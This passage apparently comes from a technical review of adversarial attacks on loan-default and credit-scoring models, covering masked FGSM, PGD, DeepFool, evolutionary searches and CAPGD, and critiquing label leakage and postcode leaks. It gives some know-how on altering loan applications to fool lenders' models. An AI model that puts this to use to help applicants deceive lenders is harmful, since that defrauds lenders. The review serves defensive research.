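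Showing that explanations change first would require increasing the attack gradually and recording when each measure leaves its normal range. The Lending Club study uses a single budget. The neural-network study tests several budgets but reports only ROC AUC across them, and it has already dropped by 0.023 at the smallest. Any warning from the explanations would have to appear at a smaller budget, and Baviskar reports no explanation measures there.

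The order can also be the opposite, as in the logistic model from the worked example. In the sum inside the logistic function, with both fields averaging zero, the applicant's income contributes 0.40 to the predicted risk and the debt ratio contributes 0.60. After the attack, the contributions are 0.36 and 0.57. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is 0.9997 and their ranking is unchanged, but the lender's decision switches from refusal to approval.

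Even if explanations do shift first in some models, a lender could not apply either similarity measure directly, because both compare the original record with the altered one and the lender receives only the file the applicant submits. It could compare this month's average explanation with last month's, but ordinary changes in who applies for loans would also move that average, and neither preprint measures how many false alarms they would cause.

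## Loan applications in which only self-reported fields can change

An applicant controls only part of a loan file, so a realistic test attack should change only that part. Work on such attacks began in 2018 with *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, in which Sarkar and three Harvard colleagues studied how small changes to user-reported data affect a model of loan grades. They believed theirs was the first study of adversarial attacks on deep learning in financial services.

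### Loan grades and a 1.3% change

Lending Club's grading model was not public, so Sarkar and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it. They used 421,095 applications from 2015, graded from A (interest rates of 5–8%) to G (25–29%). The network reproduced the platform's grade for 94.46% of test loans. An average change of 1.3% per field was enough to make it misgrade 95% of the profiles.

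That figure is less informative about applicants than the paper's framing suggests. The gradient attacks could change all 44 continuous fields, including the FICO credit score, which applicants cannot enter themselves. The figure also counts any wrong grade as a success, even a worse one. In the paper's worked example, changes of up to 4% in three inputs move a borrower from grade A to grade B, which would raise the interest rate.

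Sarkar and colleagues also devised an attack closer to an applicant's position, the Max Salience Attack. They changed one field at a time by a fixed percentage and found that the ratio of loan amount to income most often altered the grade. Changing that ratio alone worked quite well, and changing one more field worked much better. They point out that an applicant can shift the ratio by rounding the income or the loan. The attack needs no gradients, but finding the right field took many trials on many profiles, and an applicant usually submits one form and gets one decision.

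As a defence, they trained networks in rounds on unaltered loans and five kinds of perturbed data. Each round put more weight on the kinds that had caused the highest losses, and the final classifier combined the networks from all the rounds. Accuracy on the most damaging kind rose from 50% to 70%, still 24 points below the accuracy on unaltered loans. The method guarantees a bound on how far the worst-case loss can exceed the best achievable. One term of that bound is √(2 log m / T), where m is the number of kinds of data and T the number of rounds. With six kinds and ten rounds the term is 0.60, as large as the loss they reached, so the guarantee gives little support for the defence and the main evidence is the measured accuracy.

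Sarkar and colleagues noticed that a network trained on one kind of perturbation remained vulnerable to other kinds. Niewzwaag and colleagues at the University of Twente made this the main subject of their 2026 study.

### What the Twente attacks could change

The Twente group trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers of 150 units, and a transformer adapted to tabular data. They used the same 396,030 Lending Club loans as the dollar conversions above. They allowed six fields to change: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, the share of revolving credit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

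To keep the other fields fixed, they masked the gradient. Let m be a list with a 1 for every field that may change and a 0 for every field that may not. The targeted FGSM step becomes

x_adv = x − ε · m ⊙ sign(∇ₓ L(x, fully paid)),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a locked field moves by zero. PGD applies the same mask at each of its 40 steps. (Elsewhere in the field, "gradient masking" means a defence that hides useful gradients from the attacker.) The mask also blocks fractional categories, so the gradient attacks in effect move only the four numerical fields, each by up to ε = 0.1 of its range.

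Of the four fields treated as self-reported, only income comes entirely from the applicant. The debt ratio depends only partly on stated income, and lenders normally take revolving balance and utilisation from a credit report. The models also use the interest rate and sub-grade, which Lending Club set after seeing the application. The attack holds both fixed, although a higher stated income might have led to a better grade, so in this respect the test may understate how much an applicant could gain by lying.

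DeepFool, the third attack, has no ε. It looks for the shortest move that carries a record across the model's cut-off. If a linear model's score is w·x + b and the cut-off is c, that move is

δ = −(w·x + b − c) · w / ‖w‖².

In the earlier worked example, the applicant's score is −1.35, a 20% cut-off corresponds to a score of −1.386, and the squared weights add up to 1. DeepFool would raise the stated income by about $1,790 and lower the debt ratio by about 0.4 points, then enlarge both changes by 2.5% to make sure the score crosses the cut-off. On a neural network it repeats the calculation, here up to 100 times, because the slope changes as the inputs change.

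Salt-and-pepper noise, named after random black and white pixels in photographs, sets randomly chosen numerical fields in a loan file to their lowest or highest value and swaps some loan purposes and postcodes for others. It uses no gradients, and the changes aren't chosen to mislead the model. Nobody would deliberately report the lowest income in the dataset, so this is a better test of how a model handles bad data than of how it handles dishonest applicants.

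### Restricted and unrestricted attacks

ROC AUC for the models trained on ordinary data was as follows.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt and pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |

PGD lowers ROC AUC to between 0.86 and 0.87 when the mask limits it to self-reported fields, compared with 0.74 at the same ε when it can change every field.

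A drop of a few hundredths in ROC AUC can still be expensive. The logistic regression catches 75.8% of defaulters on clean data and 65.0% under PGD, so it misses about 1,300 more defaults in a test fold of 62,599 loans. The average defaulted loan in this file was $15,126, according to the notebook *Predicting Loan Repayment* (2024), which puts the extra missed defaults at about $20 million of lending.

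An obvious reason for the gap between 0.74 and 0.87 is that the unrestricted attack can change roughly fifty columns instead of four, once each category has its own column. But the two tests probably also differ in whose files they alter. At ε = 0.4, the unrestricted PGD attack lowered accuracy to 0.60. An attack on defaulters alone could not have lowered it below about 0.67, the share of all loans that the model correctly approves. The unrestricted attack therefore seems to have altered payers' files too, which by itself doubles the damage in a linear model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of locking fields.

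### Ten postcodes for 396,030 borrowers

The clean scores are puzzling because they are far above the 0.70 that Liashkov and colleagues reached on Lending Club data without leaks. The Twente group removed the issue date to prevent leakage, and the file has none of the later payment records suspected in Baviskar's study, although it does include postcodes.

Many copies of this file are in circulation. *Lendingclub’s loan default prediction* (Islam, 2023) and *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) link to different uploads of 396,030 loans. Niewzwaag and colleagues link to a larger file and describe their data as a curated subset of it. The loan averages in *Predicting Loan Repayment* combine to a mean of $14,113.89, which matches the Twente figure to the cent, so the two almost certainly used the same loans.

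*Predicting Loan Repayment* prints some of the addresses, and they look invented. According to the field descriptions, the file gives only the first three digits of each postcode, but it contains full street addresses with five-digit codes, in towns called Mendozaberg and Greggshire. The code 05113 appears in addresses in South Dakota, West Virginia, Utah and Vermont, and in the address of a naval ship. The number of columns the notebook creates implies that the whole file has only ten postcodes. Someone evidently generated the addresses, perhaps to fill in the missing digits realistically.

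The postcodes do not behave as if they were random. If they were, a model would learn to ignore them and they would do no harm. In another student project, *LendingClub notebook*, a neural network that takes the postcodes as inputs flagged 6,771 of 79,044 test loans as defaults. Of those, 6,745 were defaults, a precision of 99.6%, but the network missed another 8,913. Income, debts and credit history cannot identify 43% of defaulters with near certainty and miss almost all the others. Postcodes that occur only among defaulters would produce this result. A count of defaults by postcode would show whether such postcodes exist, but neither notebook includes one.

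The arithmetic also fits. Suppose that 43% of defaulters have postcodes found only among defaulters, and assume that 43% of payers likewise have postcodes found only among payers. Pick one defaulter and one payer at random. In 0.57 × 0.57 = 32.5% of such pairs, neither postcode gives the outcome away, and in the other 67.5% the model ranks the two correctly. If it ranks the ambiguous pairs with a ROC AUC of 0.70, the overall figure is

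0.675 + 0.325 × 0.70 = 0.90.

The DeepFool results also suggest this. Logistic regression still caught 56% of defaulters under DeepFool, even though the attack's linear approximation is exact for that model and one step should carry every defaulter across the cut-off. The ends of the 0-to-1 scale may have stopped the attack. A postcode that almost guarantees default would raise a borrower's risk score so much that no permitted change to the four numerical fields could offset it. Across all three models and every kind of training, the lowest share of defaulters caught under DeepFool was 46.7%, just above the 43% that the student's network identified.

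This makes the postcode a serious problem for any study that uses the file with its addresses. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), which appears to describe the same loans, lists the address as a source of geographic bias. Dropping the address column for that reason also removes the leak.

### The same attacks on Prosper

The Twente group repeated the whole experiment on loans from Prosper, using the borrower's state instead of the postcode and not letting the attacks change the platform's own risk scores. Without the suspicious postcodes, the models' scores on unperturbed data look like those of ordinary credit models, and the attacks do far more damage than in the first experiment.

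| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt and pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.635 | 0.700 |
| Neural network | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.587 | 0.545 | 0.690 |
| Transformer | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.638 | 0.708 |

PGD removes more than half of the neural network's advantage over random ranking, compared with about 7% on Lending Club. DeepFool leaves the network little better than random, though that result varies a lot between test folds, with a standard deviation of 0.061. DeepFool's effect is also hard to compare with that of an ε = 0.1 attack, because Niewzwaag and colleagues don't report how much it changed the fields.

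Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute the lower clean scores on Prosper to a weaker signal in the data. The postcodes are a better explanation, and they would also explain why the damage differs between the two datasets. By the formula above, the neural network's fall from 0.901 to 0.872 on Lending Club corresponds to a fall from about 0.70 to 0.61 on the pairs whose postcodes give no information about the outcome. On Prosper, the same network fell from 0.70 to 0.59. If this reading is right, the fall on Lending Club looks mild because the score includes borrowers whose outcomes could be predicted from their postcodes.

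Salt-and-pepper noise lowers the neural network's score by 0.046 on Lending Club, more than any other attack, but by only 0.008 on Prosper. The paper says the small effect on Prosper matches the main results, but in those results the noise was the most damaging attack on two of the three models. It is also the only one of the four attacks that swaps postcodes, which may explain why it does more damage on Lending Club. A swap there would remove the postcode that reveals default from some defaulters and assign it to some borrowers who repaid. Swapping one state for another on Prosper removes much less information.

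### Defended models that do better under attack

To study defences, the group trained five more versions of each model, each with 20% of the training data replaced by records altered by FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, salt-and-pepper noise or a mixture. They then tested every version on clean data and on all four attacks. Each row of the resulting grid shows whether training against one attack also protects against the others. These are the transformer's ROC AUC scores on Lending Club.

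| Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt and pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt and pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

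A transformer trained on FGSM examples scores 0.901 on honest applications and 0.980 on manipulated ones. Taken literally, these scores imply that the model would work better for a lender if applicants manipulated their applications.

The explanation is that only defaulters' applications were altered. For each model, the share of payers correctly approved is identical to three decimal places on the clean, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool tests, so those attacks left payers' applications unchanged. Each altered application is shifted by a fixed amount in a few known fields, and during training the model learns to associate that shift with default. The shift may also be easy to detect. Half of all revolving balances in the dataset lie between $6,025 and $19,620, and a shift of ε = 0.1 is larger than that range if the largest balance left in the data was above $136,000.

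Niewzwaag and colleagues similarly write that the fixed-size change creates a partial shift in the data, which the trained model learns to recognise, and that this makes altered defaulters easier to separate. But they present the higher scores as improved robustness in their abstract and conclusion. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described the effect in 2016, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. After training on FGSM examples, their image classifiers did better on attacked photographs than on clean ones. They called this "label leaking", because an attack that uses the true label can leave a predictable trace of it, and they recommended evaluating models with attacks that do not use it.

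Unless the code contains an error, the altered records used to test the defended models must have come from attacking a different model, most likely the undefended one, which the lender would no longer be using. The logistic regression trained on FGSM examples had a ROC AUC of 0.898 on clean data and 0.947 under FGSM. An attack calculated on the defended model could not have produced that increase. Leaving a file unchanged is always within the budget, so a competent attacker never ends up with a higher risk score than an honest application would have received. This is easy to prove for a logistic regression, where the attack lowers every defaulter's score or leaves it unchanged, while the payers' scores stay the same.

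According to the paper, DeepFool training is an exception because DeepFool makes the smallest change that crosses the cut-off, so the improvement reflects a hardened boundary and not a recognised pattern. The Lending Club figures are consistent with this, since the transformer trained on DeepFool examples scores almost the same under DeepFool as on clean data. On Prosper, however, the neural network trained on DeepFool examples scores 0.697 on clean data and 0.756 under DeepFool, so it too has learned to spot the altered files. The network trained on PGD scores 0.703 on clean data and 0.822 under PGD. The effects on Prosper are much smaller for the transformer and the logistic regression.

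### How far protection transfers

FGSM and PGD training have nearly identical scores in the grid. The two attacks produce the same altered records on the logistic regression, and the other models are close enough to linear in four fields that the records differ very little. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that robustness to one attack transfers to another.

Neither kind of training helps against salt-and-pepper noise. The transformer then scores 0.858 or 0.861, slightly below the undefended model's 0.864. Training on the noise itself raises the score to 0.879 but does not help against FGSM and PGD. This failure to transfer is among the study's more reliable findings, because it does not depend on scores above the clean level and also appears on Prosper. It also fits the idea that the models learned to recognise particular alterations.

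Mixed training gives the transformer most of the gains of each specialised version, and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it to lenders who don't know which attack to expect. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Under FGSM, the mixed version of the neural network has a ROC AUC of 0.912 in the main results and 0.943 in the appendix, which averages over more cross-validation runs. Much of either score probably comes from recognising defaulters' altered applications.

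The paper also concludes that the neural network and the transformer gain robustness without losing clean performance. This holds for accuracy and ROC AUC, but not for the catch rate for defaulters. At the standard cut-off, the transformer trained on FGSM examples has a higher clean accuracy than the undefended one, 84.6% against 82.4%, because it approves more people. However, it catches 68.4% of defaulters instead of 75.9%, which means about 900 more missed defaults per test fold. A lender could recover most of these by moving the cut-off, since the ranking has barely changed, but one that switched to the defended model without moving it would lend to more people who will not repay. The paper advises lenders to put the catch rate ahead of overall accuracy.

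A fair test would compute a new attack against each defended model, starting from several random points, and let the attacker change each field by any amount up to ε. It would also let some borrowers who will repay embellish their applications. They want lower interest rates too, and many borrowers who later default did not expect to when they applied. If both groups altered their applications to improve their chances of approval, an alteration would no longer reveal whether the borrower defaulted. Since ROC AUC stays the same when all scores fall equally, the test should also count how many more defaulters are approved at a fixed cut-off. The researchers should delete the postcodes from the Lending Club dataset before running the test.

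### Switching models when a file looks altered

*Explaining to defend* (Straus, Andreev and colleagues, 2026), from another Twente team that also includes Marcos Machado, proposes keeping two models. The system uses SHAP values to judge whether an application has been manipulated, and sends only suspicious ones to an adversarially trained network. That network's lower accuracy on honest applications therefore matters less. Compared with adversarial training alone, using both models raised ROC AUC on clean data by 0.0541 and left performance under attack the same.

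If the switch recovers 0.0541 by sending honest files to an ordinary model, adversarial training must have lowered performance on them by roughly that much. In the Lending Club grid of Niewzwaag and colleagues, the reduction never exceeds 0.007. The value of a switch therefore depends heavily on how a lender trains its robust model, and with the grid's training method a switch would recover almost nothing.

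Unlike the explanation-based warnings that Baviskar proposed, this design can work from the submitted file alone. Its weak point is the switch that detects altered applications. If the switch learns from alterations of a fixed size, made only by defaulters, it could pick up the same telltale shift as the models in the grid. An applicant who makes a smaller change, or spreads it differently across the fields, might then pass as honest and be scored by the undefended model. To test Straus and colleagues' defence against someone who knows about it, a lender would have to attack the switch and both models together, looking for changes that get past the switch and also lower the predicted risk.

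## Attacks that must produce a valid loan record

Even when the fields that an applicant cannot change are locked, an attack can still produce an impossible loan record. It can raise the loan amount without changing the monthly instalment, or set an income that contradicts the debt ratio, as PGD did in the earlier worked example. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have studied this problem since 2020, starting with a model that a bank was using to approve overdrafts.

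### A bank's overdraft model

When a payment exceeds the customer's balance at BGL BNP Paribas, a major bank in Luxembourg, the model either approves the overdraft automatically or recommends refusal. An employee reviews the recommended refusals and may overrule them. A customer who changes the model's output from refusal to approval therefore also avoids the human check.

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked a bank's credit scoring model with the bank's help. The model, a random forest, averages the votes of 500 decision trees and had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. Each request has 46 fields, and the researchers treated 16 of them as changeable. A confidentiality agreement kept them from naming the fields, so outsiders can't judge whether a customer could change those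 16.

The researchers first tried three standard attacks. One searches the forest's trees directly for branches to flip, and it changed the decision on 74.86% of requests. The other two, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, need gradients, so the researchers ran them on a neural network trained to imitate the forest. PGD succeeded on 17.30% of requests and Carlini–Wagner on 80.00%. None of the altered requests obeyed the bank's rules.

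The researchers made simple repairs to the tree attack so that it would leave locked fields alone, respect each field's range and update dependent fields. The repaired attack produced valid requests 0.20% of the time and changed decisions 25.85% of the time, but no request did both. An exact solver-based attack by Kantchelian and colleagues ran for 20 hours on a smaller public dataset without finding a valid example.

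### Searching by evolution

Ghamizi and colleagues then built an evolutionary search called CoEvA2. It starts with 40 copies of a refused request, each with random values in the mutable fields. In every generation it compares candidates in pairs, keeps the better of each pair, blends the survivors to create new candidates and randomly alters some of their fields. The better candidate is the one with the lower value of

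fitness = 2p + d + 100/a + 1,000v

where p is the model's probability for the correct decision (refusal), d the distance from the original request, a the overdraft requested and v the average violation of the rules. The distance is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The large weight on v makes validity the first priority.

The researchers ran the search on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused. The search found a valid request that the model approved in 17.2% of cases. In 8.45% of all cases, or about 340, the approved overdraft also exceeded 1,000 currency units. The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples. Since 340 searches with 40 final candidates each would give 13,600, that total probably includes groups of closely related requests.

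Removing distance from the original request from the formula, leaving only the rules to satisfy, cut the share of valid requests from 58.9% to zero. The original request obeys every rule, so a search that stays near it has a good chance of finding other valid requests.

The average distance was about 0.9 on fields scaled from 0 to 1, nine times the average for PGD, so the changes were not small. If all 16 fields changed equally, each would move by 22.5% of its range. The requested amount probably accounts for much of the distance, because within 200 generations the search pushed it to the highest sum the bank allows. Each search scored up to 400,000 candidates, about as many requests as the bank had handled in 30 months, and used probabilities that customers never see. The experiment shows that valid requests can fool the model, but it gives little evidence of what a customer could achieve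 with small changes and a few attempts.

As a defence, the researchers retrained the forest on 4,000 valid, correctly labelled adversarial examples, then attacked it again starting from 4,000 new requests. Every attack failed. However, the search had pushed nearly all of the training examples to the maximum amount, so the forest may only have learned to reject such requests, much as the Twente networks learned to recognise altered files. Attacks that seek a smaller overdraft would be a better test. The paper also gives no accuracy for the retrained model on ordinary requests. It recommends running the new model beside the old one and treating a request as suspicious if only the old one approves it.

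### Four kinds of rule

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) generalised the bank study to other kinds of data and divided domain constraints into four types. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) applied these types to 1,220,092 Lending Club loans in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*.

| Type of constraint | What it requires | Lending Club data |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | Locked fields keep their values | 19 fields that Lending Club controls |
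| Boundaries | Each field stays within a range | Lowest and highest values in the training data |
| Type | Counts are whole numbers, and categories come from a fixed list | One loan purpose per application |
| Relations | Fields agree with one another | 10 rules, 7 of them non-linear |

The researchers removed the fields that leak the outcome, and their models have clean ROC AUCs between 0.709 and 0.723, close to those of Liashkov and colleagues. Their results therefore rest on more credible models than Baviskar's or the Twente group's.

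The formula for the monthly instalment is a typical non-linear relation. For a loan P with a monthly interest rate r and n payments,

instalment = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

A $10,000 loan at 12% a year has a monthly rate of r = 0.01. Over 36 months, the formula gives a monthly instalment of 100 / (1 − 0.6989), or $332.14. If an attack raises the loan to $10,500 and changes nothing else, the record is invalid because the instalment should now be $348.75.

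Such equations explain why the standard attacks on the bank produced no valid requests. For a given loan amount, rate and term, only one instalment is correct. PGD changes each field separately, so its first step breaks the equation unless the new values happen to satisfy it. A rounding tolerance allows the instalment to be off by only a few cents.

The instalment rule constrains researchers who edit the numbers after the lender's software has calculated the instalment, but it doesn't hinder a real applicant. Someone who asks for $10,500 gets the new instalment automatically. According to the 2021 paper, adding engineered rules to the data protects models as well as adversarial retraining does. That defence would probably work less well against applicants than against attackers who can edit the model's inputs directly, because the software produces a consistent record even from an applicant's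 false answers.

### How CAPGD repairs a record

The 2021 framework included an attack called CPGD, which adds the rules to the quantity that PGD tries to increase:

L′(x) = L(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

The sum runs over all the rules ω. Each penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. A record with a $10,500 loan and an instalment of $332.14 misses the instalment rule by $16.61, so the penalty's gradient pushes the instalment up and the loan down. In theory this leads the attack back towards valid records, but all five Lending Club networks performed exactly as well under CPGD as on clean data.

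Simonetto and colleagues therefore designed CAPGD, short for Constrained Adaptive PGD. It works as follows:

1. The attack runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
2. It takes a step along the gradient of L′ and projects the result back into the budget.
3. It combines 75% of this move with 25% of the previous one. This momentum helps it to keep going in a useful direction.
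4. It repairs the record by recalculating every field that an equation determines. If the step led to a loan of $10,500 and an instalment of $340, the repair sets the instalment to $348.75.
5. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased L′, or if the best value so far has stopped improving.

After ten steps, the attack returns the record with the highest L′. The repair is especially important for loans. Without it, TabNet, one of the networks, still caught 30.4% of defaulters under attack, compared with 6.3% with the repair. Removing the repair made almost no difference on data about phishing websites and intensive-care patients, which have mostly linear rules.

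### MOEVA and the combined attack

MOEVA, the other attack from the 2021 framework, is a successor to the search used on the bank. It does not need the hand-picked weights in the bank formula, because it treats the model's probability, the distance and the rule violations as separate objectives. A candidate is likely to survive if no other candidate beats it on all three. The search runs for 100 generations, each of which adds 100 new candidates and keeps 200.

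In TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022), Cordy explained that a search can include the rules directly among its objectives, while a gradient attack needs a differentiable loss. MOEVA can attack tree models for the same reason, but it is slow. On one Lending Club network, it took 50 seconds, compared with 1 second for CAPGD.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then uses MOEVA only on the records CAPGD failed to flip, which cut the time on that network to 10 seconds. An altered record counts as a success only if the model misclassifies it, it obeys every rule, and its distance from the original is at most ε. The distance check is needed because the repair comes after the projection and can push a record outside the budget.

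The budget in the main tests is an L2 distance of 0.5. With fields scaled from 0 to 1, as in the bank study, the attack could move one field by half its range or ten fields by 16% each. In the smaller Lending Club file described earlier, the highest income is $8.7 million, so half the range is about $4.35 million. Switching a category changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.41, so the budget would rule it out if those columns count toward the distance. The domain constraints make a record consistent but not necessarily believable, since an applicant who overstates a salary by millions can satisfy all of them.

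### How the Lending Club models fared

Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks designed for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that weighs the fields against one another. RLN adjusts how strongly it restrains each weight, STG learns which fields to ignore, and VIME first learns to reconstruct missing values.

The attacks alter only defaulted loans that the model had correctly flagged, so robust accuracy here is recall under attack. All figures in the table are percentages of defaulters caught. The figures for adversarial training come from *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 models.

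| Network | Clean | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Clean, adversarially trained | CAA, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Four of the five undefended networks miss nearly every defaulter under CAA, although all five perform about equally well on clean data. The exception, STG, may resist the attack because it has learned to ignore some of the mutable fields, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

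The benchmark also ran attacks that ignored the relations between fields, and counted only the valid results. Every undefended Lending Club network scored the same as it did without an attack, because the attacks produced almost no valid records. RLN appeared to catch 68.3% of defaulters under attack, when the true figure was zero. A lender that runs an ordinary attack and discards the invalid examples could therefore think its model is robust when the attack was just weak.

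Adversarial training greatly helped RLN. It also helped TabTransformer, but part of that network's higher recall comes from refusing more people, since it now flags about 51% of all loans instead of 45%. These shares are calculated from the benchmark's precision and recall and a default rate of 20.1%. None of the networks performs better under attack than on clean data, unlike the Twente networks, for which the alterations revealed the label.

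The apparent collapse of STG and TabNet is partly due to the cut-off. After adversarial training, TabNet flags no loans and STG flags only 8%, but their ROC AUCs on clean data are still 0.656 and 0.679. A lender could catch more defaulters with either network by lowering the cut-off. The benchmark does not report ROC AUC under attack, so it is unknown whether the networks would then withstand one.

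### Larger budgets

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so the worst possible attack cannot become less harmful as ε grows. But CAA did less harm to TabTransformer and STG at ε = 5 than at ε = 1. As ε rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and 1, the share of defaulters that TabTransformer caught fell from 23.8% to 7.9% and 2.2%, but at ε = 5 it rose to 7.1%. STG's share fell from 59.5% to 53.6% and 38.5%, then rose to 48.9%.

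The attack must have missed altered records at ε = 5 that it had found at ε = 1, presumably because the wider space was harder to search with the same number of steps. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how well a model withstands attack, and a stronger search could lower it. Against STG at ε = 0.5, a competing search called BF* did slightly better than CAA, reducing the share of defaulters caught to 53.0% rather than 53.6%.

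### Adding synthetic loans

Simonetto and colleagues also tested whether synthetic training data makes networks more robust. They used six methods to generate synthetic loans and mixed equal numbers of real and synthetic loans in each training batch. Two of the methods, CTGAN and TVAE, are neural networks that learn the patterns in real loans and produce new records that resemble them.

On Lending Club, synthetic data did little without adversarial training. RLN caught at most 0.5% of defaulters under attack with any of the six methods. Combining the two worked much better. The table below shows the percentage of defaulters caught under CAA, followed in brackets by the percentage of all loans that the model flags on clean data.

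| Network | Adversarial training alone | With CTGAN data | With TVAE data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.3 (51) | 78.5 (60) | 66.5 (46) |
| RLN | 63.0 (45) | 54.3 (52) | 64.3 (44) |
| VIME | 10.4 (41) | 76.8 (59) | 66.1 (45) |
| STG | 12.1 (8) | 81.2 (63) | 67.8 (45) |

CTGAN gives the highest robust accuracies, but the networks trained with its data flag between 52% and 63% of loans in a population where 20% default. Few lenders could stay in business with such a model. In the extreme case, a TabNet trained with data from a third generator, GOGGLE, achieves 100% robust accuracy by flagging every loan.

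TVAE looks better when refusals are taken into account. With it, all four networks catch between 64% and 68% of defaulters under attack. They flag 44–46% of loans, compared with 42–45% for the undefended versions, and their clean ROC AUC falls by no more than 0.015. This is good evidence that a credit model can become much more robust to CAA with few extra refusals and little loss of clean performance. This may be because the networks learn to rely on the locked fields, which the attack cannot change. Measuring each field's influence before and after training would test this.

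The refusal rate also complicates one of the benchmark's general findings. With adversarial training, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy on Lending Club rises from 0.15 to 0.76, which the researchers take as a sign that the two go together. But both measures are recall, which is 100% for a model that flags everyone and zero for one that flags no one, so differences in the cut-off can create such a correlation by themselves.

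### Models that learn from examples in the prompt

A newer kind of tabular model is trained once by its developers on many synthetic tables and needs no training on the lender's data. The lender gives the model a new application and a context, which is a set of past loans with known outcomes, and the model infers the pattern from those loans. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with contexts of up to 10,000 loans.

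The study also includes a random forest and XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. For these two, CAA relies on MOEVA. The table shows the percentage of Lending Club defaulters that each model catches when it is attacked directly at ε = 0.5 and when the altered loans come from an attack on another model.

| Target | Clean | Direct CAA | Loans altered to fool VIME | Loans altered to fool TabPFNv2 |
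|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 | – |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 22.7 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 32.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 | 30.8 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

On the credit data, both foundation models do about as well under CAA as XGBoost. They do better than four of the five specialised networks, which catch between 0% and 5.6% of defaulters, but much worse than the fifth, STG. Djilani and colleagues' conclusion that the foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones is broader than these results support.

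The transferred attacks are more worrying for lenders. Loans altered to fool VIME do as much damage to XGBoost as a direct attack, and far more to the random forest. The direct search must have missed many changes that would have fooled the forest, so 27.5% greatly overstates its robustness. Only STG is largely unaffected by attacks designed for other models.

These attacks assume that the attacker can train a substitute on the same loans as the lender. To test attacks with less information, the researchers attacked a second copy of TabPFNv2 and transferred the results to the target copy. The target caught 9.2% of defaulters when both copies had the same context, 32.6% when the second copy had a different sample of 10,000 loans from the same dataset, and 46.0% when the second copy had only a tenth of the target's context. The paper's text describes the attack as more effective on this task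 with a new sample than with the exact context, but its figures show the reverse.

### Defending by changing the examples

Because these models take so much information from the context, a lender can try to make them more robust by altering the examples. Djilani and colleagues do this with a method they call adversarial in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It divides the context into five parts and attacks the loans in one part while the other four serve as examples. The altered loans replace the originals in the context but keep their true outcomes. The method then moves on to the next part, and it repeats the whole cycle up to 20 times. Each attack starts from the unaltered loans, so the changes never exceed a budget of 0.3.

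When this procedure uses CAA as its attack, the share of defaulters caught under CAA rises from 9.0% to 41.2% for TabPFNv2 and from 10.2% to 39.6% for TabICL. Ordinary adversarial training, which changes the weights, raises these shares to only 12.0% and 20.4%. The altered context hardly affects performance on honest applications. TabPFNv2's ROC AUC falls from 0.712 to 0.710, and the share of loans it flags rises by about one percentage point, so the gain does not come from refusing more applicants.

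Both models remain well behind the adversarially trained RLN and TabTransformer, which catch 63.0% and 69.9% of defaulters in the same study. The protection also depends heavily on which attack produced the altered examples. If the lender prepares the context with CAPGD, which takes less compute, TabPFNv2 catches 42.0% of defaulters when the attacker also uses CAPGD, but only 14.7% when the attacker adds MOEVA's evolutionary search.

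## FraudBench: the same attack under three evaluation protocols

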